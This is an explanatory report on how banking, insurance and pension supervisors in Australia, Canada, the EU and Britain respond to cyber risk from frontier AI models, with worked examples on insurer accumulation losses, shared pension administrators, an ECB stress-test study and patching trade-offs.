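A cyberattack on an employer can also hurt its pension fund. Howell (2026) asks in *Pension scheme cyber risk* whether cyber risk is a matter for the "covenant", the employer's ability to support its pension scheme. If a cyberattack bankrupted a manufacturer, its fund would lose the company that was supposed to make up any shortfall.

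### How one flaw can lead to 900 insurance claims

Insurers are also targets. The German insurer Einhaus filed for insolvency in August 2025, two years after a ransomware attack (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026, *Cyber insurance unpacked*).

But many insurers also sell cyber policies, which cover costs such as restoring a customer's systems and the business lost in the meantime. Insurers can cope with a steady stream of separate ransomware attacks, but Currat and colleagues consider accumulation risk much harder to cope with. This is the risk that a single event, such as a cloud outage or a widely exploited flaw, leads to claims on many policies at once.

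Suppose an insurer sells cyber policies to 10,000 small companies for €5,000 a year each, and collects €50 million. In a normal year, 1% of them claim €200,000 each, so the insurer pays out €20 million. As long as the attacks are unrelated, the total doesn't vary much from year to year. Even 130 claims, which would cost €26 million, would be very unusual.

Now suppose that 3,000 of these customers use the same remote access program, and its maker publishes a patch for a critical flaw. Each day 150 customers install the patch, so the last finish after 20 days. When attacks begin, they damage a third of the companies still unpatched.

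| | Attacks begin after 16 days | Attacks begin after 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| Customers without the patch | 600 | 2,700 |
| Claims | 200 | 900 |
| Cost to the insurer | €40 million | €180 million |

Including normal claims, the insurer pays €60 million in the first case and €200 million, four times what it collected, in the second. The only difference between the cases is the attackers' speed, which the strongest AI models are likely to change. The insurer could lose this money even if it patched its own systems on the first day.

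If the insurer uses the program too, its own computers may be down when the claims arrive. Many cyber policies also include help from forensic experts and lawyers, and 900 customers would want that help in the same week.

An insurer can reduce its losses by capping what it pays per claim. A limit of €100,000 would reduce the €180 million to €90 million, but customers would bear the other half. It can also exclude some events, such as attacks by foreign states. Such exclusions are hard to apply when nobody can prove who was behind an attack, and a customer may discover only afterwards that the policy excluded the worst case. Currat and colleagues warn that a large enough event could threaten insurers' solvency despite these limits and exclusions.

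The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets global standards for insurance supervision, says cyber risks could cause losses on cyber, property and liability policies at the same time. Separate policies make cyber risks easier to count, and the IAIS's *Global Insurance Market Report (GIMAR)* (2026) says insurers have made good progress in moving the risks into them.

Insurers estimate losses from cyberattacks with models from a small number of vendors. If a vendor assumes that attackers need two weeks to exploit a flaw after a patch is released, every insurer that uses its model may underestimate the losses from the same event.

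The risk to insurers is less alarming partly because cyber insurance is still a small business. It covers only about 1% of the world's losses from cyber incidents, according to an estimate that Currat and colleagues cite. A large insurer with many other kinds of policy could probably survive the bad year in the example, though a small specialist might not. But such low coverage also leaves companies to bear nearly all the losses themselves.

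Supervisors were paying attention to accumulation before Mythos. In December 2025 the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) called for better data and more advanced modelling of it, according to European Pensions' *EIOPA deep dives in five areas in financial stability report*. In Canada, OSFI plans to monitor how selected insurers write cyber policies and cover AI risks, Canadian Underwriter reports. A supervisor could also ask an insurer which programs most of its policyholders use. The insurer in the example may not know that 3,000 of its policyholders use the same program, but it could ask them when they renew.

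### Australia: one letter for banks, insurers and pension funds

In late 2025, a few months before the Mythos announcement, APRA reviewed how selected large banks, insurers and superannuation trustees, which run Australia's workplace pensions, were using AI. All the firms were adopting AI, for example to sort insurance claims or detect fraud, but their controls had not kept up.

Many board members did not know enough about AI to challenge what managers told them, and boards relied too much on vendors' presentations. Firms were not consistently patching fast enough for the threat. Their rules on who may use which system had not been adapted to AI agents, and AI-assisted programming was producing software changes faster than the usual checks could handle. Many firms did not block unapproved AI tools and relied instead on written policies or on spotting misuse afterwards. Few had tested how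 they would replace a critical AI supplier.

APRA (2026) published these findings on 30 April in a letter to every firm it supervises, so pension trustees got the same text as banks. Most of the letter concerns firms' own use of AI. In the one paragraph on models such as Mythos, APRA reports that firms recognised the need for a "step change" in their cyber practices. APRA sets no deadline and does not ask for a reply, but it threatens stronger supervision, and enforcement where appropriate, if a firm fails to manage its AI risks.

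Two of APRA's expectations are especially relevant to pension funds. APRA expects firms to know their suppliers' suppliers. If a fund's administrator rents computers from a cloud company and uses an AI model to answer members' questions, the fund depends on the cloud company and the model's supplier without having a contract with either. APRA also expects firms to have a credible fallback wherever AI supports a critical operation. McCarthy Hockey, who signed the letter, extended this second expectation to sovereign access risk in her June speech.

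The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which supervises markets and firms' conduct, followed on 8 May with an open letter. It called on all its licensees and market participants to strengthen their cyber resilience urgently.

#### Nine roundtables

In June and July the two authorities held nine roundtables with more than 600 people from over 380 organisations. Participants included pension trustees, insurers, banks, mortgage brokers and financial advisers. The authorities also invited important suppliers that they do not regulate, which gave them a chance to speak directly to companies they normally reach through other firms' contracts.

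APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) summarises the discussions. Participants all agreed that basic security mattered most, including knowing which systems a firm has, patching them on time and keeping backups that work. They were interested in using AI for defence but said that few firms could yet do so reliably at scale. Like the firms the FCA questioned in Britain, they did not regard AI as a substitute for the basics.

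Participants also worried about slow decisions. If a board first discusses whether to shut down a service during an attack, the delay may do as much damage as a technical weakness. They wanted boards to settle such matters beforehand, including who may act without asking for approval and which services to restore first.

The paper ends with a checklist for boards that covers four areas. The right-hand column of the table gives invented examples of what a fund that outsources its administration could show.

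| Area | Question for the board | What an outsourcing fund could show |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Has the board decided who can order a shutdown, and tested this under pressure? | A drill in which the chair cannot be reached two days before pensions are due |
| Basic security | Can the firm fix critical flaws fast enough? | The administrator's patching dates for the past six months |
| Suppliers | What happens if a supplier that many firms share fails? | A payment run completed without the administrator |
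| Cooperation | Is the firm working with others on shared risks? | One security test of the administrator, arranged with its other clients |

The meetings averaged more than 40 organisations each, so firms were unlikely to describe flaws they hadn't fixed. The paper has no figures on how fast firms patch or how many have tested their backups, so it is better evidence of what worried firms than of how well prepared they were. The meetings may have helped small firms most, because some larger firms offered to share what they had learned and arranged workshops afterwards.

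In the joint announcement, ASIC commissioner Simone Constant said attackers were using frontier models to find and exploit flaws that might previously have taken a team of professionals months to find (ASIC, 2026). Her claim goes further than most of the public evidence. Britain's NCSC said in November that none of the AI-assisted incidents it had seen relied on newly discovered flaws.

### Canada: a warning that may have missed pension plans

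OSFI sent its warning on 29 April, one day before APRA. It emailed the chief technology, information security and risk officers of Canadian financial firms, including the big banks and insurers. Reuters obtained the email through an access-to-information request. Its story, carried by GDN Online, quotes OSFI as saying that models such as Claude Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation". Stanciuc (2026) observes in *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* that regulators seldom name a product.

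The government blacked out parts of the email. OSFI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a public bulletin dated April, probably contains most of the removed advice, because it fits the email's description of itself as a bulletin of sound practices and uses similar words.

In its April bulletin, OSFI advises firms to test and install patches faster, and to isolate systems they can't patch immediately. It acknowledges that frequent patching can cause outages, and that suppliers may struggle to keep their services running while they patch. It also warns that firms without AI in their defences could face a "widening capability gap", but does not say what a firm should do if it cannot get the strongest models. The Canadian government said it had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, but Reuters could not establish which banks, if any, were using the model.

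On 13 July, a few days after Reuters sent it questions, OSFI posted a second bulletin, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is mainly about firms' own use of AI. It suggests that firms limit what AI agents can do, rehearse an AI outage, keep manual procedures as a fallback, and require suppliers to disclose how they use AI. It also suggests using AI, including frontier models, to decide which flaws to fix first.

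#### Which of this reached pension plans

A pension plan could use much of this advice, especially on suppliers and manual fallbacks. But both bulletins address "institutions" and refer to OSFI's guidelines for financial institutions. OSFI counts pension plans separately, and supervises about 400 institutions and 1,200 plans, according to its *2023-2024 Annual Report to Parliament on the Administration of the Privacy Act*. Reuters does not mention pension plans among the recipients of the email, and a small plan is unlikely to have a chief technology officer to receive it.

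The May issue of OSFI's newsletter for pension plans, *InfoPensions* (2026), followed the email. It covers investment choices, annual filings and unclaimed pensions, but does not mention AI or cyber risk.

OSFI's *Technology and cyber security incident reporting* includes a separate advisory under which Canadian pension plans should report incidents to OSFI. OSFI receives these reports after an attack has happened, whereas the April bulletin was meant to help firms prepare for one.

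In *Superintendent and Chief Actuary discuss pension plan ecosystem*, OSFI's head, Peter Routledge, says that OSFI treats private pension plans differently from banks and insurers because the plans are not standalone businesses. OSFI concentrates on whether they can pay benefits in the long term and less on their daily operations.

That makes sense for investment risk, and by this measure Canadian plans are doing well. The May newsletter estimates that more than 90% of the plans that promise a fixed pension had enough assets at the end of 2025 to cover what they owed. OSFI estimates that the median plan had 128% of the assets it needed. But even a plan with that much will pay late if its administrator's computers are down when pensions are due.

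### What European, British and international authorities have said

In the EU, pension funds got much the same message as banks. On 31 July the authorities for banking, insurance and markets published a joint statement for all types of firm that DORA covers, including insurers and occupational pension funds. The statement, European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks from frontier AI* (2026), encourages firms to improve how they prevent, detect, manage and recover from attacks. An annex lists possible measures but adds no requirements.

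Some of these measures go beyond what most other authorities asked for. Firms should keep their source code secret, because a model can search leaked code for flaws. They should also patch their backup systems, which may otherwise have the same flaws as the main systems. Boards should consider their indirect exposure to the models as well as their own use of them. This applies even to a pension fund that uses no AI, because its administrator or an attacker may use it.

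The statement also covers suppliers. The authorities have asked the critical providers they oversee how they are dealing with these models, and expect to include the subject in their 2027 examinations. A specialist pension administrator would benefit from this if it rents its computers from one of those providers, but nobody would examine the administrator itself.

The same statement covers Dutch pension funds. It allows national supervisors to set their own expectations, and in the Netherlands the central bank is responsible for doing so.

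EIOPA regularly rates the risks to insurers and pension funds. In July EIOPA (2026) raised its rating of digital and cyber risk for insurers to "high", citing frontier AI, geopolitical tensions and the cyber policies that insurers had sold. In October, EIOPA's *Quarterly risk assessment of the EU insurance industry* (2026) still described the risk as elevated and expected to get worse. European Pensions' *Materiality of digitalisation and cyber risks for IORPs rising* (2026) reported that EIOPA's July rating for pension funds was "medium", also with a worsening outlook.

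Rating insurers higher is reasonable because pension funds do not sell cyber policies. But the outlook for insurers comes from a survey of 23 national supervisors, so it shows how worried those supervisors are, not how well firms would withstand an attack.

The IAIS has made the effect of AI on insurers' cyber resilience one of its three main themes for 2026. So far this has produced analysis but no instructions. According to InsuranceBiz Africa's *IAIS mid-year GIMR 2026 reflects sector stability amid global uncertainty* (2026), supervisors were still assessing how frontier models affect insurers' resilience. The IAIS plans to publish a fuller report at the end of the year.

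British insurers and pension schemes received different guidance on AI. On 15 May, the Treasury and the two authorities that supervise insurers issued a joint statement on frontier AI. The Pensions Regulator, which supervises workplace schemes, did not sign it. On 20 May the regulator published its own AI plan, which is mainly about how schemes and their administrators use AI. *TPR clarifies expectations for responsible use of AI in workplace pensions* (2026) lists increased cyber threats as a risk alongside scams and bias. The joint statement gave banks and insurers more advice on faster patching than the Pensions Regulator gave schemes in May. Corporate Adviser reports that the regulator promised more detailed guidance later in the year.

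### When many small funds share one administrator

Like banking supervisors, nearly all these authorities say their demands should be proportionate, meaning lighter for small and simple firms. DORA, for example, exempts pension funds with 15 or fewer members and has simpler rules for those with fewer than 100.

Small funds may rely on a large administrator, which is a problem for a supervisor that starts with the largest funds. If 60 funds with 4,000 pensioners each use the same administrator, a failure there could delay the pensions of 240,000 people. The supervisor would still examine a fund with 100,000 pensioners before any of the 60.

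None of the 60 funds can do much about this alone. If the funds are about the same size, each provides less than 2% of the income the administrator gets from the group, so the administrator can refuse when one fund asks it to install critical patches within two days. If each fund sends its own list of 50 questions, the administrator's staff have to answer 3,000, which leaves them less time to install patches.

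The funds would do better to send one list and pay for one thorough test together, though they may need permission. APRA and ASIC advise firms to seek an exemption from Australia's competition authority if their cooperation could raise competition problems, for instance because it involves sharing commercially sensitive information.

A supervisor can help by identifying which funds share an administrator and judging the administrator by the total number of people it serves. The European statement gives some basis for this because it lists interconnectedness among the factors that determine what is proportionate, while APRA's letter mentions only size, scale and complexity. The supervisor could then ask each fund for little paperwork but expect the administrator to patch as fast as a large bank. It would usually have to enforce that patching standard through the funds' contracts with the administrator.

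Each fund can also prepare to repeat last month's payments as a fallback. If 12 of its members have retired since then and 10 pensioners have died, the fund would miss 12 payments and make 10 by mistake, but the other 3,990 pensioners would get their money on time. For this to work, the fund has to keep a secure copy of the payment file outside the administrator's systems, and its bank has to agree in advance to accept it.

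## Does this supervision make firms safer?

Nobody has yet measured whether the supervisory response to frontier AI models has made banks, insurers or pension funds safer. The closest evidence comes from an earlier cyber stress test, which the ECB ran in 2024. *Disciplining digital risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) found that banks with unusually low security spending increased it greatly after the ECB announced the test. The paper's evidence that these banks then suffered less harm is much weaker.

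### Documents, systems and harm

A supervisor's request can lead a bank to write a document, change its systems and, ideally, suffer less harm, but each of these can happen without the next. A bank might promise in its action plan to patch its remote access gateway within two days and then fail to do so. Or it might keep the promise and still lose customers' data because an attacker talked a help-desk employee into resetting a password.

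Harm from cyberattacks is the outcome that matters most, but most of the evidence does not measure it. It is the hardest outcome to measure because successful attacks are rare and banks do not publicise all of them.

| Evidence | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Action plans sent to the ECB | Documents |
| The FCA's review and the Australian roundtables | What firms said about their systems |
| Verizon's patching figures | Changes to systems, at organisations of all kinds |
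| The ECB's 2026 annual review | Supervisors' judgement of banks' systems and controls |
| The study of the ECB's stress test | Mainly spending, with some data on systems and harm |

Verizon counted actual repairs, but its figures cannot show whether supervised firms repaired more than others.

### What the stress test did to security budgets

The ECB announced the test in March 2023 and ran it from January to July 2024. In the scenario, an attacker had got into a bank's most important systems, and the bank had to restore them from backups. All 109 large banks completed a 395-item questionnaire. At 28 of them, supervisors also checked the answers on site and made the bank restore real systems. The ECB published no results for individual banks and promised that the test would not directly affect their capital requirements.

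Abidi and colleagues studied whether the prospect of close supervision is enough to make a bank spend more on security. Economists expect banks to spend too little on security because other banks share the benefits, which is also why no single bank would pay to search shared software for flaws. In the study's simplified model, every bank benefits equally from every other bank's efforts, and each of N banks does only 1/N of what would be best for the group. If the supervisor sets a standard, banks below it do just enough to meet it, and the others change nothing.

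#### The comparison and the result

The final sample has 96 banks and covers 2019–21 and 2023–24. Abidi and colleagues left out 2022 because banks reported that year's figures in early 2023, some before the announcement and some after.

The study uses each bank's size, finances, staffing, past attacks and other characteristics to predict its security spending. It calls a bank a "laggard" if its spending in 2020 and 2021 fell short of the prediction by more than the median bank's did, so half the banks are laggards by definition. It then compares how the two halves' spending changed after the announcement, using the annual security costs that banks report to the ECB.

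Laggards' spending rose by 81% relative to the other banks', though this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 200%. In simple averages, laggards had spent €53 for every €100 that the others spent. Afterwards, on the same scale, laggards spent about €105 and the others €115, so the laggards had almost caught up. The effect came from the extremes, as banks in the lowest quarter greatly increased their spending compared with the highest quarter, while the two middle quarters hardly differed.

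Spending across all the banks rose by about 45% after the announcement. This is weaker evidence that the test had an effect, because there was no group of untested banks for comparison.

#### Whether the money reduced harm

The study also has data on attacks. The table shows how the averages changed between 2019–21 and 2023–24.

| | Laggards | Other banks |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | +100% | +15% |
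| Successful attacks | −24% | −3% |
| Losses from attacks | −34% | −67% |
| Time to detect an attack | +11% | −26% |
| Time to recover | +42% | +56% |

None of the differences in the last four rows is statistically significant. Recovery took longer in both groups, which is a poor result for a test of recovery, though attacks may also have become harder to recover from. The laggards were also not measurably less secure before the announcement. They had slightly fewer successful attacks than the other banks and recovered faster, but these differences could also be due to chance.

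Abidi and colleagues separately estimate that, after adjusting for banks' characteristics, laggards' reports of significant attacks fell by roughly half relative to the other banks'. They think this may reflect better security but cannot rule out that banks changed what they reported.

The evidence on systems is mixed too. Across all banks, the number of critical systems past the end of their supported life fell by about 34%. (The researchers give 41%, but that is the raw coefficient, not the percentage change it implies.) Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues also write in *Can Supervisory Scrutiny Discipline Cyber Risk?*, a summary for the Oxford law faculty's blog, that laggards replaced old systems faster than their peers. The paper's own estimate does not establish this, because the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

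#### Other explanations for the spending

The EU adopted DORA in late 2022 and gave banks until January 2025 to comply, so banks had another reason to spend more in these years. Those that were behind probably had the most to do to comply. Abidi and colleagues write that they know of no other event likely to have affected laggards differently, but they do not discuss DORA.

Some laggards might also have recovered without supervision. A bank whose spending happened to dip in 2020 and 2021 would count as a laggard, and its spending would probably have returned to normal anyway. The two groups' trends did not differ measurably before 2023, which is reassuring, but three years is a short period to judge by.

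Abidi and colleagues write that they based their predictions on 2019–21, but they list 464 observations, and 109 banks could supply at most 327 in three years. This may be a labelling mistake. But if they included later years, some banks would count as laggards partly because their spending rose after 2023, which is the effect they are trying to measure.

The researchers attribute the increase to scrutiny because it was larger among laggards that supervisors had examined more intensively, at 90% compared with 21% for the rest. The gap narrows to 96% compared with 80% when they sort banks only by the severity of what supervisors found. Banks may also have had a financial reason to respond, because the findings fed into each bank's annual review, which can lead to higher capital requirements.

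Three of the six researchers work at the ECB, one as head of its stress test experts, and outsiders cannot check the confidential data. Still, the result is plausible and encouraging for the ECB's July letter, under which the ECB also questions each bank individually without an automatic penalty. The result is less informative about patching, which the test did not cover.

### What "92% of banks" counts

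The 92% figure that Walker reported from the ECB's 2026 annual review counts banks with a cyber or technology deficiency, not the number of deficiencies or successful attacks. A bank with one incomplete backup policy counts the same as a bank with forty unpatched servers.

The share of banks with at least one deficient control can be high even if most controls work. The ECB's technology questionnaire rates banks on 35 kinds of control. Suppose each control at each bank has a 7% chance of being deficient, independently of the others. About 93% of controls would then be sound, but 92% of banks (1 − 0.93³⁵) would have at least one deficiency. If banks halved the chance to 3.5%, that share would fall only to 71%. It could therefore stay high for years while banks improved a great deal.

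The number of faults supervisors find also depends on how closely they look. The European Banking Authority found in February that national and EU supervisors had become substantially better at overseeing technology risk, largely because of DORA, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA follow-up report on ICT risk assessment under SREP* (2026). Better examiners find more faults in the same bank. They may also judge the same control more harshly when attackers become faster.

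Whether banks fix their deficiencies is a better test of supervision than whether supervisors find them. After the previous year's review, the ECB (2025) told banks to correct problems that included weak plans for keeping their technology running, and it used legally binding measures for severe weaknesses found in inspections and comparisons between banks. To judge whether this worked, we would need to know how many of the severe weaknesses were still uncorrected a year later.

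Nearly three-quarters of banks received poor scores, which is more worrying than the 92%, because a score reflects how serious a bank's problems are and one small fault should not be enough for a poor one. The review is therefore good evidence that many banks have work to do. But it does not show how the banks would have done without supervision, so it is poor evidence about whether supervisors have helped.

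### When faster patching helps and when it harms

Supervisors almost everywhere have asked firms to patch faster. The ESRB warns that faster patching can make systems less stable, and that supervisors' own rules on testing and approving changes can slow firms' defence. Whether a bank benefits from patching faster depends on how likely an attack is and how often a hurried patch breaks something.

Suppose a bank receives ten critical patches a month. If it tests each patch for 14 days before installing it, 0.5% of them break a service. If it installs them after two days, 2% do. An outage costs €200,000 and a successful attack costs €5 million. On an internet-facing system, each unpatched flaw has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of letting an attacker in. On a system deep inside the network, the chance is 1 in 100,000.

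With 14 days of testing, the internet-facing system accumulates 10 × 14 = 140 days of exposure a month. The expected number of successful attacks is 140 ÷ 10,000 = 0.014, with an expected cost of €70,000. The expected number of outages is 10 × 0.5% = 0.05, with an expected cost of €10,000, so the total is €80,000. Installing after two days cuts the expected cost of attacks to €10,000 but raises the expected cost of outages to €40,000, so the total falls to €50,000.

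| Expected monthly cost | Outages | Total, internal system | Total, internet-facing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install after 14 days | €10,000 | €17,000 | €80,000 |
| Install after 2 days | €40,000 | €41,000 | €50,000 |
| Install after 2 days, with better automatic tests | €20,000 | €21,000 | €30,000 |
| Staged rollout on days 2 and 3 | €13,000 | €14,500 | €28,000 |

Fast patching helps on the internet-facing system but does harm on the internal one. The two simple policies cost the same when the daily chance of attack is 1 in 20,000. A supervisor that imposed a two-day patching limit on every system would make this bank's internal systems more expensive to run and, on balance, no safer. But if stronger AI models made attacks on the internal system ten times as likely, fast patching would be better there too.

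The daily chance of attack also changes over time. If attackers need ten days to turn a patch into an exploit, a bank that installs the patch on day nine is safe from that exploit. Installing it on day two, with less testing, would cause more outages and prevent almost no attacks. If attackers need only a few hours, each extra day of testing increases the risk of attack.

#### Testing, staged rollout and isolation

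The third row of the table shows the case where automatic tests halve the failure rate of hurried patches to 1%. Hurrying is then less risky, but still not quite worthwhile on the internal system.

In a staged rollout, the bank installs the patch on a tenth of its machines on day two and on the rest on day three. Suppose this reveals three-quarters of the faulty patches, at a cost of only €20,000 each because so few customers notice. The extra day adds some exposure, but the total is still the lowest in both columns. (The calculation leaves out the time a bank spends waiting for a corrected patch.)

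A bank can't install a patch in stages on an old ledger that runs on a single machine, but it can isolate the ledger from the rest of the network. If this cuts the daily chance of attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, the monthly cost with 14 days of testing drops from €80,000 to €17,000. For such a system, isolation lowers the cost more than fast patching would, and the bank can keep its careful tests.

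#### Why incident counts can mislead

On the internet-facing system, cutting the patching time from 14 days to two would raise the number of outages from 0.6 to 2.4 a year, but reduce successful attacks from about one in six years to one in 42. Over three years, a supervisor would expect about seven outages instead of two, and probably no successful attack under either policy. The bank would therefore report more incidents even though it was safer. Supervisors who want banks to patch faster should accept some additional small outages, and judge the policy by exposure times as well as incidents.

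Faster patching also creates a risk that a bank would miss if it considered only its own systems. At present, a bank that waits two weeks to install a patch can learn from others whose systems broke on the first day. If every bank installs the same patch within two days, most of that warning disappears, and a faulty patch can disrupt many banks at once. Supervisors could preserve some of the warning by arranging for banks to report failed patches to one another within hours.

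### Old plans, paperwork and shared suppliers

Critics can object that an action plan is out of date by the time a supervisor reads it. The ECB's deadline fell a month before AISI published its "Zero Energy" results, so some of the plans' assumptions are surely outdated.

However, much of a good plan goes out of date slowly. In the patching example, a new model changes the chance of attack but not the failure rates or the list of old systems. A bank that wrote down its assumptions can update the chance of attack and see which systems now need faster patches. A supervisor's request can also change what banks do before anyone reads their replies. In the stress test study, laggards' spending had already risen in 2023, before the ECB released the final scenario.

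Paperwork is a more serious problem, especially for banks with few security staff. If each of the stress test's 395 items took an hour and a half to answer, the full set would take nearly 600 hours, or about six hours each for a team of 100 but three weeks each for a team of five. The ESRB counts dealing with regulators among the fixed costs that most burden less well-equipped firms. The stress test study cannot show how much of this work is useful, because a bank's security spending may include consultants who fill in forms as well as engineers who repair servers.

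Some questions are worth a bank's time because answering them reveals something it did not know, such as a gateway missing from its list of systems. Supervisors can also save banks time by asking for records they already keep, such as installation dates, instead of new written descriptions. The ECB postponed its annual questionnaire for this reason. It also told finance ministers in November that digital tools were making its supervision more efficient (ECB, 2026), but a tool that helps officials read reports faster does not help banks write them faster.

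Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues suggest in *Cyber risk and bank supervision* that supervisors concentrate on the weakest banks, because uniform demands burden banks that already comply and put too little pressure on the rest. Their results support this, since almost all of the difference came from the extremes. A supervisor could ask every bank for a short set of figures and save the long questionnaires and inspections for the worst quarter. The figures would have to include some evidence that officials can verify, or a weak bank could avoid attention by describing itself favourably.

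The criticism that supervisors miss shared suppliers is the hardest to answer by supervising individual banks better. If forty banks can each install a patch within two days but their common supplier takes ten days to write it, every bank could pass its examination and still be exposed for up to twelve days after attackers learn of the flaw. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns of heavy reliance on a few outside providers.

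Supervisors can also oversee critical suppliers directly, as the EU and Britain do with some of them, and test the financial system as a whole. Altiorem's *Cyber risk stress testing for banks* contrasts tests of individual firms with tests of the system, drawing on exercises by the Bank of England, the Danish supervisor and the ECB. A system-wide test would simulate the forty banks all losing the same supplier on the same morning. The banks might discover that thirty planned to move to the same replacement, which could take on only five.

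Scrutiny of individual banks can even make their shared dependence on a supplier harder to see. In the stress test study, payments to outside technology suppliers fell sharply across all banks after the announcement, while payments to technology companies within their own groups rose. A group's own technology company may still rent its computers from the same cloud provider that other banks use, so the shift may make banks look more independent than they are.
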